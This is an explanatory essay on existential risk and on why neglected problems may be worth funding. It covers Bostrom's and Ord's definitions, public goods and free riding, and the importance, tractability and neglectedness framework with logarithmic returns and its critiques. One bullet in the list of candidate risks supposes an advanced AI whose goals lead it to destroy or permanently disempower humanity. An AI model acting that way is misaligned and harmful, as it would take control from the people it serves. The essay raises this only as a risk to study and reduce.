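# Why neglected existential problems get taken up, and what prevents the work from being done

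## What is an existential problem, and what makes one neglected?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war is the most familiar example. An existential problem is the practical task of reducing such a risk. A small field of study has developed around these risks since the early 2000s, and many of its members think too few people work on reducing them, given what is at stake.

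The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A global disaster is "endurable" if humanity can recover from it or cope with the damage, and "terminal" if it wipes humanity out or cripples it for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would be endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Genocide is terminal for the people it destroys, but it is local, so it is not an existential risk.

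A decade later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) reworded the definition, so that an existential risk threatens the "premature" extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable" development. The addition of "premature" matters because humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, so only an early end is a catastrophe worth trying to avert. "Desirable" matters because a civilisation could survive in a state so bad that survival was worth little. *The Precipice*, a book for general readers by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out, but not a new dark age that eventually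 ends.

Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would miss some cases that Greaves (2023) describes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Survivors of a nuclear war might live on at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced society. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. A broader definition covers these cases, but Greaves also points out that nobody living just after such an event could be certain that it was permanent. Judgements that something is an existential catastrophe therefore have to rest on what people can reasonably expect to follow from it.

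Whether humanity can recover from a catastrophe matters a great deal, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in a thought experiment that Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the surviving 1% rebuilt civilisation, nearly all of human history would still be to come, and extinction would prevent it.

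Whether the 1% would rebuild is much less clear than the thought experiment suggests. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), written with funding from Finland's foreign ministry, notes that no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, so there is no precedent. Bostrom leans towards recovery and argues that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why people would not start again. Researchers often use a wider label, global catastrophic risk, for dangers on this scale whether or not humanity would recover. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) cite thresholds of between 10% and 25% of the world's population dead, but note that none of the definitions in use is settled.

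Four candidates come up more than any others:

- **Engineered pandemics.** Natural diseases that kill quickly tend to kill their hosts before they can spread, and a designer might produce a pathogen that escapes this limit.
- **Nuclear war.** Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet, and in one model that the Global Priorities Project cites, an exchange of 4,000 weapons makes it impossible to grow food for four to five years.
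- **Advanced AI.** People might build a system more capable than themselves and give it goals that lead it to destroy or permanently disempower them.
- **Asteroid impact.** A large enough object would do what an asteroid probably did to the dinosaurs, though the chance in any one century is extremely small.

Only the asteroid is natural. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which is good evidence that they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. It has no such record with the other three, so Bostrom attributes most of the risk to human activity. When he wrote, people who had studied the total risk this century typically put it at 10% to 20%, but their estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement.

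### Two meanings of "neglected"

Calling a problem neglected can mean that few resources go to it, or that fewer go to it than should. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* distinguishes these two meanings and uses the first. The essay comes from the online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people with similar aims, also uses the first meaning.

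Suppose a town has a broken footbridge and a flood wall. Mending the footbridge would cost £200,000 and save three people a few minutes a week, and the council spends nothing on it. The council spends £2 million a year on the flood wall, and its engineers can show that every further pound, up to a total of £5 million a year, would prevent more than a pound's worth of damage. The footbridge is neglected in the sense that it receives nothing, but that is as much as it should receive. The flood wall is underfunded by £3 million a year, even though it is the largest item in the budget.

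The first sense only requires counting, while the second includes a judgment. Anyone who says a problem gets less than it deserves has already decided that more should be spent, so they can't use the neglect as a reason for spending more. It is clearer to use "neglected" for the first sense and "underfunded" for the second. The count matters only because it may indicate how much good further work would do, which is what a donor wants to know. Oesterheld (2020) makes this point about the measures most people use in practice, which are easy to apply but are only proxies.

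The count also depends on how broadly one defines a problem. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, another essay from the same circle, uses nuclear war as an example. Governments and campaigners have worked for decades to prevent one, so the problem as a whole may not be neglected. But part of it is, because far fewer people have worked on how to produce food if a nuclear war blocks the sunlight.

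### Some economics

Suppose a manuscript contains 100 errors, and each proofreader catches 60% of those that remain. The first finds 60, the second 24, and the third about 10, an average of about 31 each. A fourth would find about 4. This is the marginal value of a proofreader, the good done by the next one, and an author deciding whether to hire another should consider it rather than the average. The decline illustrates diminishing returns, in which each additional unit of resources achieves less than the one before.

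Donny Feng draws the same idea as a curve, with resources on the horizontal axis and total impact on the vertical. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, and its slope is the marginal value of additional resources. If work on a social problem follows such a curve, a problem that has received few resources is still on the steep part. This is why people who compare problems consider how much each one already receives, as well as how large it is and how easy it is to make progress on.

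The other three terms concern who pays and who benefits. Suppose six households share a dark stairwell. A lamp would cost £30 and be worth £10 to each household, or £60 in total, so it is worth buying. But a household that bought it alone would pay £30 for £10 of benefit, so none does. The light is an example of what economists call a public good. Nobody can be excluded from a public good, even if they didn't pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others.

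If the households agree to pay £5 each, they each come out £5 ahead. But a household that backs out and leaves the other five to pay £6 each comes out £10 ahead. This is free riding, and if enough households try it, the stairwell stays dark even though they all wanted the lamp.

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people other than the person acting. Someone who plays loud music at two in the morning keeps the neighbours awake, and someone who gets a flu jab helps protect their colleagues. Even without ill will, people tend to do too much of what harms others and too little of what benefits them, because they don't experience those effects themselves. The lamp is another example, since five-sixths of its benefit would go to households other than the buyer's.

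Safety from extinction has both features of a public good, on the largest possible scale. Nobody can protect one country from the end of humanity and leave the country next door exposed. Bostrom argues that even a large nation that paid for this protection would capture only a small part of its value, and that a world government would hardly do better, because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born. They might pay the present generation enormous sums for a little more caution, but they have no way to make the offer.

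Someone may still provide a public good if they value it enough to pay for it alone. If one household comes home late every night and values the light at £40, it will buy the lamp itself and the others will benefit for free. Asteroid defence may be like this. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build a defence for the whole world without waiting for anyone else to agree. Giving up a dangerous line of research is the opposite case, since a single country that carries on may undo the restraint of all the others. Free riding is therefore a bigger obstacle to reducing some existential risks than others.

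### The puzzle

Few people say they are indifferent to whether humanity survives. In the 2020 AlterNet interview *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe*, Ord remarked that a lot of people, if asked, would say the long-term future matters as much as the present, "but their actions don't really reflect that".

Ord worked on global poverty for years and pledged to give away at least a tenth of all earnings, then came "only reluctantly" to existential risk and built a career around it. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord later capped personal spending at £18,000 a year and signed over the book's advance and royalties to charities that protect the long-term future. Other people have given larger sums or changed careers for the same reason.

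The field is still small. Bostrom called the lack of systematic work surprising in 2002 and the lack of academic attention "striking" ten years later. Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for the phrase "existential risk" and found 455 documents up to 2024, most of them published since about 2010. This count is only a rough guide, because it leaves out research on pandemics or nuclear weapons that never uses the phrase, as well as much that the field publishes outside journals, and it includes some papers about "existential risks" to particular industries. But the field would still be small even if the true number were much higher.

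One possible explanation is that people do not value the work, even if they tell interviewers that they do. Some have ethical reasons. Greaves notes that it is unclear whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, on views that count only harm to particular people or that put the relief of suffering far above the creation of happiness. Others may never have considered the question, or may be unable to feel the difference between a million deaths and a billion, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. If this explanation is right, people would decline to pay for protection even if it were sure to work and everyone else were paying too.

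Or people may value survival but lack the incentive to act on it, like the households on the stairwell. Whoever acts bears the burden, while nearly all the benefit goes to others. In that case, people who give nothing on their own would vote for a tax that everyone had to pay, and a company that ignored a danger while its rivals did the same would accept a rule that applied to them all.

A problem may also be neglected because people who have both the concern and the incentive cannot turn them into work. Bostrom mentions that the research cuts across many disciplines, that the largest risks do not suit standard scientific methods, and that new money might go to minor risks that an established discipline already knows how to study. If such obstacles were the cause, we would expect to find unspent funds, capable applicants without posts, and useful results that nobody takes further.

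Each explanation calls for a different remedy. People who do not care need persuading, those who care but wait for others need different incentives, and where the will and the money already exist, the work needs training, management and better institutions. More than one explanation may be true at once, since one may apply to voters and another to companies or research funders. Low spending doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three would produce it. Better evidence comes from how people respond when others are certain to contribute, when the danger becomes vivid, or when someone offers to pay for the work.

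## Why would a neglected problem be the better one to work on?

Effective altruists use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework to compare problems by size, ease of progress and existing resources. It began as a set of rough questions at an American charity evaluator, and within two years a researcher in Oxford had turned it into a formula. The formula favours neglected problems only if returns diminish in a particular way, which is why much of the argument is about whether they do.

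### From a checklist to a formula

GiveWell spent its early years looking for charities with strong evidence behind them. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) explained why a new branch of the organisation would compare whole causes instead. Staff had found it very hard to judge a single project without knowing who else funded the field and what those funders ignored. They planned to spend about 20 hours on each of many causes, asking what the problem was, what anyone might do about it, and who was already working on it. They wanted causes that received unusually little from philanthropists relative to their importance and tractability. One of the first they looked at was detecting asteroids that pass near the Earth.

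Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, set out the criteria more fully a year later, when the team was choosing areas of American policy to fund. *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014) defined importance as the humanitarian benefit of a political victory, tractability as the prospects of winning one, and crowdedness as how much advocacy already pushed for similar goals. Karnofsky thought the team could tell an enormously important area from a reasonably important one, but little more, and warned that the criteria overlapped, since gaps in the existing effort are one reason to expect a newcomer to achieve something. The team therefore looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and did fairly well on the others, instead of multiplying the three together. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving.

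Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to estimate the value of researching a question when nobody knows how hard it is to answer. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gives the expression kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the answer a year sooner, k reflects how likely further work is to succeed, and z is the total spent so far. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce GiveWell's criteria, but noticed that B, k and 1/z corresponded to them, and took this as some evidence that the informal version was sound. The evidence is modest, because criteria that loose would have fitted many formulas.

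80,000 Hours, which had also been using the informal version, published a quantitative one in 2016. Its authors at first scored tractability by qualitative judgement. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) announced a new definition, the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and credited Cotton-Barratt's help. The three factors then became ratios:

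- **Importance** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply them, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar, or marginal value.

Suppose a disease would kill 20,000 people a year if nobody fought it, and the world spends $10 million a year fighting it. If increasing spending by 1%, or $100,000, solves another 0.07% of the problem, it saves 14 more lives. Saving each of those lives costs about $7,000.

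The ratios work only if all three refer to the same problem and the same resources. Much of what scientists learn about ageing, for instance, comes from biomedical research with other aims. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, neglectedness covers only the money and people aimed directly at a problem. Indirect work lowers tractability instead, because other researchers will already have tried many of the promising approaches, so doubling the small direct effort will add less.

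### The same formula in calculus

Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, and let p(R) be the share of it that is solved when people spend R dollars. The good done so far is I × p(R), and the next dollar adds

I × p′(R),

where p′(R) is the slope of the curve of progress against spending. Multiplying and dividing by R leaves the value unchanged but splits it into three parts:

I × p′(R) = I × [R × p′(R)] × 1/R

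Here, I is importance. R × p′(R) is tractability, the return to a proportional increase in spending, because a 1% increase costs R/100 dollars and solves about p′(R) × R/100 of the problem. The last factor, 1/R, is neglectedness, the proportion by which one more dollar raises the budget.

In the 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt called this kind of factorisation "mathematically trivial" and defended it as practical. People find it hard to guess the slope directly, but they can look up a budget and at least argue about how much of a problem a 10% larger budget would solve.

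Because the split holds for any smooth curve, it cannot show that neglected problems are better. A small R makes 1/R large, but it might make R × p′(R) small by the same proportion. The case for neglected problems needs a further assumption about the shape of the curve, and the usual one is that progress grows with the logarithm of spending:

p(R) = a × ln R + c

The slope of this curve is a/R, so tractability, R × p′(R), is the constant a. The value of the next dollar is then I × a/R. If two problems are alike except that one receives ten times as much funding, the next dollar does a tenth as much good on the better-funded one. Each doubling of funding also solves the same amount of the problem, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

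Diminishing returns can follow other curves. The proofreaders in the earlier example found 60 errors, then 24, then about 10, a faster drop than the 60, 30 and 20 that a 1/R rule would give. A logarithm can also describe only part of any real curve, because it rises without limit and nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Returns usually diminish because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of childhood vaccination. It is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already fund it heavily, so it is less likely to be the best choice for the next donor. The order in which people take opportunities explains why returns fall, but not why they would fall in proportion to 1/R.

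Cotton-Barratt's answer, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), starts from the fact that we don't know how much some problems would cost to solve. We can estimate fairly well the cost of giving every child a laptop, but our estimate for an economical fusion reactor could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Cotton-Barratt simplifies by supposing that such a problem has an unknown difficulty D, where spending less than D achieves nothing and spending D solves the whole problem.

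If we are unsure even of the order of magnitude, we have no strong reason to think that D lies between $10 million and $100 million rather than between $100 million and $1 billion. A simple way to represent this is to spread the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, from the lowest plausible difficulty x to the highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

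ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose x is $1 million and y is $10 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases, so each has a 25% chance of containing the solution, and each doubling has a chance of about 7.5%. The chance that the z-th dollar solves the problem is 1/z divided by the constant ln(y/x). Actual progress would come in a sudden jump, but expected progress, which is all a donor can estimate in advance, grows logarithmically with spending.

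The match with 1/z is not exact once work has begun. If people have spent $100 million without success, they have ruled out the lower half of the logarithmic range, and the chance that the next doubling of spending will succeed rises from 7.5% to about 15%. A Pareto distribution, another way of representing ignorance, treats every scale of difficulty alike. With it, the chance that the next dollar succeeds is exactly proportional to 1/z however long people have been trying. In both cases, 1/z accounts for most of the variation in the chance of success.

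Knowing something about the problem can change how likely a doubling of the budget is to solve it. If a project includes a routine task that costs $1 billion, such as delivering a vaccine to most of the world, doubling its budget from $1 million to $2 million cannot complete the project. There may also be a slow method that is certain to work for $100 billion, in which case there is a large chance that solving the problem will require that amount.

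Someone else will often solve a problem later if we do not solve it now, so an extra dollar mostly buys an earlier solution. Cotton-Barratt's December 2014 essay allows for this by supposing that other funders increase their spending at a steady rate whatever we do. The value of an extra dollar is then roughly

B × p ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed at a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much as it had so far. These figures give $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt offered them as a quick illustration and asked for better-researched ones.

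### Fields with many problems

Many efforts are made up of separate problems, and in these the actual benefit, as well as the expected benefit, can grow with the logarithm of spending. Suppose a field contains ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and that solving the harder ones is no more valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten, and each group of ten will bring the same benefit.

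Researchers do not know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field in which they divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, the value of further work fell by a factor of 1.4 as total effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. Logarithmic returns would have given a factor of 2, so the logarithm is a better approximation when difficulty varies more widely.

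Some historical evidence also supports the pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt reached the same prediction from theory before he came across Rescher's work. He adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown steadily despite exponentially rising spending. Neither trend is conclusive, because drug development may have slowed for reasons other than running out of easy discoveries, and counts of discoveries or drugs do not measure how much good each one does.

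The curve is least certain at its beginning, where the most neglected problems are. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields, but in new fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so returns declined more slowly. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* (2024) derives a family of curves in which marginal value falls as some power of spending. That power is one for the logarithmic curve and a half for the square-root curve. On the square-root curve, a hundredfold difference in spending makes only a tenfold difference to the value of the next dollar.

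### Why tractability may vary less than neglectedness

A problem that receives a thousandth of another's funding could still be a worse choice if it were a thousand times less tractable. Cotton-Barratt's formula suggests that such a difference would be unusual, because it uses only the logarithm of the guess about how much more work a problem needs. If fusion needed 10,000 times the resources spent so far instead of 100 times, the estimated return would fall from $22 to $11. If instead the world were already spending ten times as much on fusion each year, the return would fall from $22 to about $2.

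Thomas Kwa generalized the argument in 2022. Kwa's baseline is a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected. A problem a tenth as tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, to have a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. If so, most problems that people seriously consider lie within a hundredfold range of tractability.

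Spending varies far more. 80,000 Hours' scoring table for neglectedness covers annual spending from $100,000 to $100 billion, a millionfold range. The organization estimated that the world spent about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000 to one.

Kwa's limits do not apply to every problem. A perpetual motion machine is impossible, and nobody has a plausible way to start work on teleportation, so more money for either would achieve almost nothing. The argument also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, so it is not evidence for them, though it is often used that way. In practice, it helps people decide what to investigate. If a problem is solvable and people have some idea of how to begin, errors in estimating its tractability will probably matter less than errors in estimating its size or funding.

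### Two problems under two curves

Suppose there are two diseases, each of which would kill 20,000 people a year if nobody fought it. The world spends $10 million a year on one and $10 billion a year on the other. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the budget solves the same share of the problem. Suppose that share is 5% for both diseases, which saves 1,000 lives a year. Doubling the budget then costs $10 million a year for the neglected disease, or $10,000 per life saved, and $10 billion a year for the well-funded one, or $10 million per life saved.

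Suppose instead that returns are linear, and that spending $20 billion a year on either disease would save everyone from it. Each extra $1 million then saves one person, whichever disease it goes to and however much others have already spent.

| | $10 million disease | $10 billion disease |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns: share solved by doubling the budget | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic returns: lives saved by an extra $1 million | 138 | 0.14 |
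| Linear returns: share solved by doubling the budget | 0.05% | 50% |
| Linear returns: lives saved by an extra $1 million | 1 | 1 |

With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does 1,000 times as much good for the neglected disease. Even if that disease were 100 times less tractable, the full width of Kwa's range, the dollar would still do ten times as much good there. If the two diseases were equally tractable, the advantage would be about 32 times with square-root returns, and there would be no advantage with linear returns.

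On 80,000 Hours' scale, where every two points represent a factor of ten, a problem with a budget of $10 million scores 8 for neglectedness and one with a budget of $10 billion scores 2. The organisation is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their total scores differ by four or more, so a six-point gap would be enough. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it thinks the true differences are smaller because a very high score may be a mistake.

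The marginal advantage of a neglected problem also shrinks as people act on it. If donors raised the smaller budget to $100 million, the thousandfold advantage would fall to a hundredfold, and at $10 billion it would be gone. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt, in a 2016 talk, separates the question of where the next person should go from how much the world should spend in total. Climate change may deserve one of the largest budgets of any problem and still be a poor choice for an individual donor if other problems are much further below the budgets they deserve.

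The example also doesn't explain why everyone else passed over the neglected disease. They may have had good reasons, and 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a useful sign only where other people's reasons are bad. They may, for instance, care less about the people affected. Suppose others divide their money so that the last dollar does equal good everywhere by their own standards. A donor who shares those standards gains nothing by seeking out small budgets, but one who values a problem's victims ten times as highly will judge that a dollar spent on that problem does ten times as much good. 80,000 Hours applies this to future generations, whose interests it thinks society greatly undervalues.

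### When the factors should merge

In the linear rows of the table, the framework gives the right answer only because tractability is 1,000 times lower for the neglected disease, which exactly cancels its neglectedness. Few people would describe the diseases that way, because a dollar does the same good for both. The well-funded disease looks more tractable only because doubling its budget means spending 1,000 times as much. Anyone who judged the two equally easy and gave them the same tractability score would wrongly conclude that the neglected one was 1,000 times the better choice.

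In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) find it natural to separate tractability from neglectedness when returns diminish, especially when they are logarithmic, because tractability is then a constant that reflects how hard the problem is overall. When returns are linear, tractability rises with every dollar that others spend and is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty.

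They suggest a different split, into the problem's overall easiness and what they call leverage. Overall easiness is the average share of the problem solved per dollar over the whole cost of a full solution. Leverage is how much more the next dollar solves than that average dollar. Suppose the first $1 million achieves nothing and each doubling after that solves 10% of a problem, so a full solution costs about $1 billion. When spending stands at $10 million, the next dollar solves about 15 times as much as the average one. At $500 million, it solves less than a third as much.

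If returns are linear, every dollar solves the same amount of the problem, so leverage is always one and drops out of the calculation. Tractability and neglectedness then merge into a single factor, the share of the problem solved per dollar, and the size of the existing budget no longer matters. Kwa's example is a heap of rubbish in a back garden. To decide whether to pay for another truckload to be removed, we need to know what a truckload costs, not how many have already gone.

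Preparing for a nuclear winter involves both kinds of work. Up to a point, each extra tonne of stored grain feeds about as many people as the one before, so a donor can compare its cost with the number of people it would feed and ignore how much others have stored. Nobody knows how hard it would be to find a cheap way to produce food without sunlight, and the first few million dollars spent on that research are likely to buy more progress than the same amount added to an established programme.

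## When does the argument from neglectedness fail?

The case for working on neglected problems depends on two assumptions, that each dollar achieves less than the one before it and that other people have left a problem alone for some reason besides its merits. Either assumption can be false. Critics have also found faults in how people measure neglectedness and combine it with importance and tractability.

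### When only the last dollar counts

*Against neglectedness*, a critique of 80,000 Hours' version of the framework, points out that partial progress on some problems is worth almost nothing. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and an unfinished fusion reactor supplies no power. The last dollar spent on such a problem achieves far more than the first, so returns increase rather than diminish.

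Suppose two vaccines would each save 10,000 lives and cost exactly $100 million to develop. Funders have spent $10 million on the first and $99 million on the second, and nobody plans to spend more. A donor with $1 million can save 10,000 people by finishing the second vaccine, but would save nobody by adding to the first.

Donors seldom know the cost so exactly, so each extra dollar buys only a chance of finishing. Suppose the cost could be anything up to $200 million, with every figure equally likely. The $10 million already spent on the first vaccine has ruled out costs up to that amount, so the next $1 million has a 1 in 190 chance of completing it. For the second vaccine, the chance is 1 in 101. If donors are unsure even of the order of magnitude, and the cost is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from $1 million to $1 billion, the chances become about 1 in 48 for the first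 vaccine and 1 in 230 for the second.

| What donors know about the cost | Expected lives saved by $1 million after $10 million of spending | Expected lives saved by $1 million after $99 million of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $100 million | 0 | 10,000 |
| Any figure up to $200 million, all equally likely | 53 | 99 |
| Each tenfold range from $1 million to $1 billion equally likely | 207 | 43 |

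As in Cotton-Barratt's model, uncertainty about the cost can make expected returns diminish. This is the reply to the objection in *Concave and convex altruism* (2022), but the table shows that it works only when the uncertainty is wide. The uncertainty is usually wide for research on an unfamiliar problem, but a donor asked to help finish a half-built laboratory should consider the remaining cost.

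The example also assumed that nobody else would add money. If others are certain to finish the vaccine eventually, an extra dollar brings the date forward by the same amount whether it arrives early or late, which supports the claim in *Against neglectedness* that every contribution to such a project is worth the same. But extra money then once again does more where the existing budget is smaller. An extra $1 million brings the vaccine about ten weeks closer if others spend $5 million a year, compared with about one week if they spend $50 million.

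Set-up costs create a milder threshold. *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) considers fish used as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes, two causes that almost nobody works on. A newcomer has no earlier work to build on, must hire beginners whom nobody can train, and must win over donors who have never heard of the problem. Suppose this costs $400,000 for each cause. A donor who gives $100,000 to each of five new causes achieves nothing directly, while one who gives $500,000 to a single cause pays for $100,000 of useful work.

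The formula can represent set-up costs, because it holds for any curve. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025; ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness) recommends considering the gain over the whole curve as well as the gain from the next dollar. A large funder can therefore have good reason to enter a field that a small donor should leave alone. The first attempt in a new field also shows whether the cause is promising, and *A cause can be too neglected* accepts that this information may be worth more than the set-up costs.

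The formula breaks down when nobody has spent anything on a problem, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. *Against neglectedness* argues that this is fatal, but it is only a reason not to split marginal value into three factors in such cases. A donor can still ask what the first $1 million would achieve.

### When other funders know what they are doing

Suppose two diseases are alike except that one would kill ten times as many people. If returns are logarithmic, a funder with $110 million who wanted to save the most lives would give $100 million to the larger disease and $10 million to the smaller one. The next dollar would then save the same number of lives on either, but someone who looked only at the budgets would wrongly favor giving it to the smaller disease.

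Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness avoids this mistake, because the larger disease's importance cancels the smaller one's neglectedness. But donors often know little about importance and tractability. Suppose a donor judges two problems equally important and tractable, and finds that one receives ten times as much money. If the other funders chose at random, the next dollar does ten times as much good on the less funded problem. If they share the donor's aims and know more, the better funded problem must be more important or tractable than the donor judged, and the next dollar does the same good on either.

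A donor who found these two explanations equally likely would expect the dollar to do 5.5 times as much good on the less-funded problem as on the other. Even a donor who was 90% sure that the other funders had judged correctly would expect it to do 1.9 times as much.

Donors who choose among a charity evaluator's top recommendations may have that much trust in each other, since most of them want the same thing and have read the same research. This is less true of donors to charity as a whole. *Against neglectedness* found that 4 of the 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most important problem in the area. The count is rough and leaves out how much each charity spends. It also doesn't show that the other 72 are misinformed, because people who run a home for retired donkeys may care more about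 donkeys. But a donor who cares just as much about hens has reason to expect good opportunities to help them, whether the others are mistaken or have different aims.

*Against neglectedness* uses the same evidence against the framework. If funders choose badly, they may also have missed good opportunities in fields that already have plenty of money. Global health was such a field when GiveWell began comparing its charities, and much of GiveWell's early influence came from directing donors to better ones. The argument from neglectedness therefore works best where funders choose badly between problems but well within them. This may be common, since a malaria programme employs people to find the best ways of fighting malaria, but hardly anyone has the job of choosing between malaria and asteroid defence.

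### When there is a good reason for the neglect

A small budget can also be a sign that a problem isn't worth working on. Suppose that out of 100 problems, 20 are worth working on and 80 are hopeless or trivial. Other people judge them well, and neglect only 10% of the worthwhile problems but 90% of the rest. Of the 74 problems that nobody is working on, only 2 are worthwhile. A donor who picked one of the 74 at random would have less than a 3% chance of choosing a worthwhile problem, compared with 20% for a random choice from all 100.

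Now suppose that all 100 problems mainly affect people who can neither pay nor vote, so others leave 90% of them alone whatever their merits. Of the 90 untouched problems, 18 are worthwhile, the same 20% as among all 100. Neglect is then no longer a sign that a problem isn't worthwhile. It isn't a sign that the problem is worthwhile either, but if it is, its cheapest opportunities are still available.

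The explanation for a problem's neglect has to be one that would apply even if the problem were serious and solvable. One such explanation is that future generations cannot pay for their own protection. Low spending is harder to explain in this way when success would reward whoever achieved it. For example, many businesses would pay for better forecasts, so if few people use a forecasting method, others may have tried it and given up.

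People can easily invent an explanation for neglect after the fact. A good one should also predict something else, such as which similar problems do receive money, or how spending changes when the supposed obstacle disappears.

### One fact, three scores

Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, describes how scorers can count low spending more than once. A problem with little funding scores high on neglectedness. It may then also score high on importance, because so much of the harm remains, and on tractability, because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches.

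Suppose one problem gets a tenth of the funding of another, and this makes the next dollar spent on it ten times as valuable. Someone who also doubled its importance score and tripled its tractability score because of the funding gap would calculate a 60-fold advantage instead of a tenfold one.

Wiblin, who later wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to the framework, suggests rating each factor while holding the others constant. He would ask how important a problem would be if nobody were working on it, or how tractable it is compared with equally neglected problems, and ask the same questions of every problem. One reader objected that this breaks an overall impression of a cause into three parts and then recombines them, losing some information at each step. The objection is fair if the overall impression came first. The method is more useful to someone who can look up a budget and the size of a problem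 but cannot directly judge what the next dollar would do.

### What to count

In an essay first published in 2017, Oesterheld argued that even if we know a problem's budget, we cannot tell how much good additional money would do without knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve. Ten million dollars might be most of what it costs to rid a region of a parasite, but it would hardly begin to pay for reforming how the world is governed.

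The argument can also fail when a field will soon receive much more money. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a chapter from a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a child who has fallen into a shallow pond. If somebody is already wading in, a second rescuer adds nothing, even though nobody has reached the child yet. Similarly, if a field receives $1 million this year and will receive $100 million next year, an extra $1 million now may only buy work that others would pay for in the first four days of next year.

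Feng argues that in a neglected field, others are usually less likely to duplicate a new donor's work, and the donation may even attract others to the field. But a small field can be about to grow, as AI safety research was a few years ago, so a donor needs a forecast of the field's spending as well as the current figure.

A problem's budget leaves out some contributions and includes some that achieve nothing. For example, activists who campaign for nuclear power as a remedy for climate change spend money opposing activists who campaign against it. *Against neglectedness* observes that even if the two sides cancelled each other out exactly, their spending would make climate change look less neglected.

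The count also depends on where we draw the problem's boundary, as the example of nuclear war showed. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* favors looking at particular solutions, but acknowledges that there are more solutions than problems, that nobody can list them all, and that nobody has thought of some of them yet. A reasonable rule is to count other people's money to the extent that it does the same job as ours. By this rule, money for missile treaties hardly counts when we consider funding research into growing food without sunlight.

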